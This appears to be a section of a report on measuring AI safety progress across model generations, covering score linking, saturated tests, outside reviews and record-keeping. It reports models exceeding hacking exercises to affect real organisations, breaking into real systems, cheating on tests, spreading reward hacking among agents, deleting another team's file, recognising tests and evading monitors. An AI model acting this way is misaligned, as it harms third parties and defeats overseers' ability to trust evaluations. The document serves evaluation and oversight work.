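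Tests are most realistic when they run in the real world, but misconduct there can hurt people. UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access in its hacking exercises. In 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI no longer gives models this access as standard. Its follow-up experiments were entirely simulated, and GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of part of their analysis.

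Evaluators can use internal measurements to test a model that recognises tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted the testing pattern from Opus 4.6's activations, both written and unwritten signs of awareness declined in the three tests that had shown them. If an evaluator does this and misconduct rises, the original score was too good. This is more reliable than asking the model whether it noticed the test, because a deceptive model could lie. But with a closed model, the developer has to run the check or let someone else do so.

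Outside reviewers with confidential access can address both problems, since they can see unpublished results and how the company produced them. To study the July incident, Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group read versions without the sensitive details. Reviews can also cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

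Preparing for a review can reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

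How much the public learns from a review depends on its terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing and METR changed only minor points at its request. The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, as it did in November. METR may disclose the removal and say whether the missing material affected the conclusions, but readers cannot check that judgement themselves.

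## Keeping scores comparable from one model generation to the next

To show that safeguards are improving, evaluators need to score successive models on the same scale. But most AI benchmarks saturate, or become too easy for the best models, within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators then switch to a harder test, and scores drop even if the models are no worse.

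### Linking an old test to a new one

Linking puts two tests on one scale by using either questions that appear in both or test-takers who took both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that shared test-takers work especially well for language models, which don't tire or improve with practice.

Suppose two tests each measure the share of attacks a model resists. On the old test, generation 1 scores 60% and generation 2 scores 80%. On the new, harder test, generation 2 scores 50% and generation 3 scores 55%. Nobody has run generation 3 on the old test, but generation 2 has scores on both, which can be used to link the two scales.

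The simplest method adds points. Generation 3 beat generation 2 by 5 points on the new test, so its score on the old scale would be 80 + 5 = 85%. The alternative adds log-odds:

logit(generation 3 on the old scale) = logit(0.80) + logit(0.55) − logit(0.50) = 1.39 + 0.20 − 0 = 1.59

which corresponds to 83%.

Adding points is valid only if a one-point gain on the new test is worth one point on the old test at every score level, which can't be true near the top of the scale. If generation 3 had scored 75% on the new test, adding points would put it at 105% on the old scale, while adding log-odds would put it at 92%.

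Adding log-odds assumes that any improvement multiplies the odds of resisting an attack by the same factor on both tests. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues also use, this means the tests have equal slopes, which there is no general reason to expect. The table shows how much this assumption matters in the example.

| Assumption | Generation 3 on the old scale |
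|---|---|
| A point on one test equals a point on the other | 85.0% |
| Equal slopes in log-odds | 83.0% |
| The old test's slope is twice as steep | 85.7% |
| The old test's slope is half as steep | 81.6% |

Evaluators can't tell which row is right if generation 2 is the only model scored on both tests. With one shared model, they can estimate how much harder the new test is, but they need several, at different levels of ability, to compare how steeply scores rise with ability on each test.

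Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line that predicts new scores from old ones for two real changes of test. If the slope is 1, adding is legitimate on the chosen scale. For the seven models scored on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, the slope was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, a model with eight times another's horizon on the new version would have only about 5.6 times the other's horizon on the old one.

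Costa's other case was the exam MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six models had scores on both, and the slope between the two sets of scores was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in points. Adding gains across the two exams in log-odds would therefore have been about right, while adding them in points would have overstated later gains by almost a third.

This favours log-odds, but only weakly, because the 95% interval for the 0.98 estimate runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa estimates that evaluators would need 23 to 31 shared models to have a good chance of detecting a slope 10% away from 1. Both cases also concern capability, and safety tests may be harder to link because a developer can block the attacks used in one test without making the model more resistant to those in the other.

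Chance also affects the scores. If each test in the invented example contained 400 attacks, generation 3's 5-point lead over generation 2 would have a margin of error of 7 points. By the log-odds method, generation 3's score on the old scale would have a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 88%. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem than the choice between 83% and 85%.

An error in the link also carries over to the scores of every later model. If generation 2 scored too high on the new test by chance, generations 3, 4 and 5 will all look too weak next to generation 1, although comparisons among those three are unaffected. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) warns that treating linking error as independent of the other errors misstates the uncertainty of later comparisons.

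Evaluators can spread the risk over many links between tests. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores because it would have connected too few tests. Their scale is least certain at the frontier, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model fails a test, evaluators can't tell from the scores how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

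Another approach extends a test instead of replacing it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) first calibrates a set of items on a panel of models, keeping only those that at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, the method generates items near that model's limit and places them on the existing scale. The scale gives all items the same slope, so it relies on an assumption similar to the one behind adding log-odds.

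If the old model is still available, evaluators can avoid the arithmetic by running it on the new test. This is the only way to find out how generation 1 would fare against attacks invented after its release. But if it resists none of them, evaluators learn only that it is worse than the models that resist some.

### Saturated tests and inflated scores

Safety tests saturate when models almost never misbehave, just as capability tests saturate when models pass everything. Measuring small differences between models then takes a very large number of runs. To show reliably that one model misbehaves in 0.8% of runs and its successor in 0.4%, evaluators would need nearly 6,000 independent runs of each.

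Evaluators can delay saturation by making the test harder. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizon took people eight hours or less. By late 2025 frontier models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Evaluators can also get more information from existing questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates ability with a formula that accounts for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. This could postpone saturation, because differences on the hardest questions affect the estimate more than they affect a plain percentage. Time-to-break has no ceiling, but each time the safeguard improves, the next measurement takes more expert hours.

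A test can also look saturated because models cheat on it. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.6 described Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as saturated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models weren't warned against cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Without cheating, their average pass rate was 26.1%. If newer models are better at finding such shortcuts, their scores will rise faster than their ability.

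Safety evaluators also want to track cheating itself, but the published rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators, models and detection methods. Earlier audits of Cybench, for example, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Cheating rates also depend on the instructions models receive. In one experiment, warnings that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned.

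The presence of other agents can have an even larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate cheating in teams, and an evaluator who switched between the two set-ups would see a jump that didn't come from any change in the models.

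### Too few frontier models

The frontier contains too few models to match Costa's 23 to 31 shared models. Under the earlier definition, with a margin of 5 index points, only three of the models named there were at the frontier when GPT-6 Astra led. Evaluators can include older models in the link, but those may score near zero on the new test.

Having few models also makes it hard to detect a trend. Suppose four frontier models come out each year, and the success rate of a standard attack varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference between two years' averages then has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so a real fall of 10 points could not be distinguished from no change. With 16 models a year, the margin would be about 6 points. Testing each model on more questions would barely help, because most of the variation is between models.

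An evaluator who only wants to describe this year's frontier doesn't need that margin, since the four models are the whole frontier. The margin matters when someone uses the average to predict how well the next model will resist attack, or to credit the change to better methods.

The same problem affects attempts to detect sudden changes. Ho and colleagues simulated capability scores and found that, with moderate noise, they could detect a doubling in the pace of progress in two to three months. But in simulations where the pace stayed constant, their method still detected a change 38% of the time on average. Safety scores come from fewer tests and fewer models, so a sudden fall in robustness would probably be harder to distinguish from noise.

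### Safeguards that change between tests

Linking requires the shared model to be the same on both tests. A commercial model may change between tests, because its filters run on the developer's computers and the developer can change them without renaming the model or telling users. Developers' constant repairs to their safeguards are good for security but make scores harder to compare.

In the invented example, suppose the developer tightened generation 2's filter after the old test, and that without that change generation 2 would have scored 40% on the new test instead of 50%. Generation 3 would then lead the original generation 2 by 15 points, and adding log-odds would put it at 88% on the old scale. The evaluators would report 83% and underestimate the progress.

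They can guard against this by running both tests on the shared model on the same day, or by repeating a small fixed set of old questions whenever they return to a product, since a shift in those scores means something has changed. Costa recommends that evaluators repeatedly test a panel of open-weight models, because downloaded weights stay the same. The panel can show whether a test or its grading has drifted, but it can't replace repeated tests of the best closed models, because open-weight models usually lack the filters that protect those products.

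### What existing efforts can show

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, gives many models the same tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

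The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. The order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 14.1%, which suggests real progress, although that also depends on Claude Opus 5's interval.

The tracker is still a snapshot of cheating, because it doesn't yet show how scores change over the years. The best model is already at 0.8%, so the benchmark may not stay useful for long for comparing the top models. Gray Swan already has a version 2.0 of its benchmark for indirect prompt injection, so linking scores between versions will soon matter there too. The company's record of public attack contests goes back further, with 19 since September 2024. In the November 2026 contest, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards in 0.3% of attempts and those of Nvidia's Nemotron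 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. The participants and their tools change between contests, so success rates from different contests form a trend only if some of the same models are tested each time.

METR wants to chart a general trend, rather than a ranking, in how well automated monitors work as both the monitor and the monitored model improve. In its early results from 2025, models with longer time horizons were better monitors and also better at evading monitoring. METR hopes to work out how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. A reliable trend would let a developer estimate monitoring accuracy for a model it had not yet built.

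Two findings suggest that such a curve will need more than one variable. After training directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool it, even though GPT-4o may be about 25 times as large. Monitors also did much better when they could read the model's reasoning, so a trend fitted to models that write down their plans might not hold if later models stop doing so. The horizontal axis is also a problem, because Costa's comparison shows that METR's time horizon changed scale between versions.

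Governments can repeat their own private tests over many years. UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023. For its trends report, it usually ran each task ten times per model. Using one team and one set of tasks removes many of the differences that spoil other comparisons, but scores can still shift when the set-up changes. When UK AISI improved the tools and instructions around one model, that model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

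UK AISI's capability charts often plot the best result so far, so the line never falls. This works for capabilities, since an ability that exists in one model remains a risk. It would work poorly for safeguards, because the line would stay high even if every new model were easier to break than the last. For cheating, the institute has so far published something closer to a snapshot. In July 2026 it tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

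### One index or several

A single index of alignment progress would be easy to follow, and results from measuring capability this way are fairly encouraging. Ho and colleagues' one-number scale explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Officials deciding whether safeguards are keeping up may also prefer one number to several.

Safety scores seem to have less in common. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs on Gray Swan's test, well behind the leaders, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. An index that averaged the two results would not accurately describe either one.

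An average can also rise while the weakest safeguard gets worse. Suppose a model blocks 98% of attacks on biology, 94% on chemistry, 90% on hacking and 70% on fraud, an average of 88%. If its successor blocks 99%, 98%, 97% and 62%, the average rises to 89%, but fraud attacks succeed more often. Publishing the lowest score as well would reveal this. Evaluators should still treat that score with care, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low, and adding more tests can only lower it.

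The choice of weights is arbitrary as well. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on their scale. A safety index has the same weakness. Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 benchmarks to add to its existing 17, so a plain average could change considerably even if the models didn't. The measures in this field also use different units, such as hours for time-to-break and percentages for interpretability coverage.

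Publishing a target gives developers a reason to optimise for it. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data so that models can't memorise the answers, but a developer can still build similar scenarios and train on those. This is a good result if it makes agents more honest in general, but if they only learn to behave well in tests, which they may recognise, the score will improve without any benefit to users. A single index would concentrate the pressure to optimise on one number.

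Publishing the measures separately is therefore better. Costa reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts of AI capability, after reviewing 16 ways of measuring progress and finding none that could replace the rest. Publishing several scores also makes them harder to game, though a developer can still choose which one to advertise.

### The minimum record

Later evaluators can link a score only if they know how the original testers obtained it. The table lists the minimum information they need, with an invented example for a time-to-break test.

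| Item | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 to 4 December 2026 | Nobody can tell which models were at the frontier or which attacks were public |
| Exact model | Model X, version of 12 November, highest effort setting | A later test may use a different version under the same name |
| Safeguards in place | Refusal training and the public product's filter, last updated on 30 November | A change of filter looks like a change of model |
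| Tester | Four specialists from an outside company, who could see the filter's verdicts | Differences in skill or access look like differences in safety |
| Effort | 160 hours in total, 2 universal jailbreaks | A short search looks like a strong safeguard |
| Uncertainty | 80 hours per break, 95% interval 22 to 660 | Readers mistake luck for progress |

The record should also name the version of the test and the standard of success, because a new version can change the scale. For forecasts, Costa also asks for the tools, the judge, the computing budget and the linking method. Some of this is becoming standard practice. METR staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their evaluations. In 2025, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

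Evaluators should keep the result for every question as well as the overall score. Ho and colleagues had to work with overall scores because question-level results were missing for many benchmarks. With question-level results, a later researcher could drop faulty questions, compare two test versions on the questions they share, and recalculate the link under different assumptions. Testers who need to keep their questions secret could publish the results with code numbers in place of the questions.
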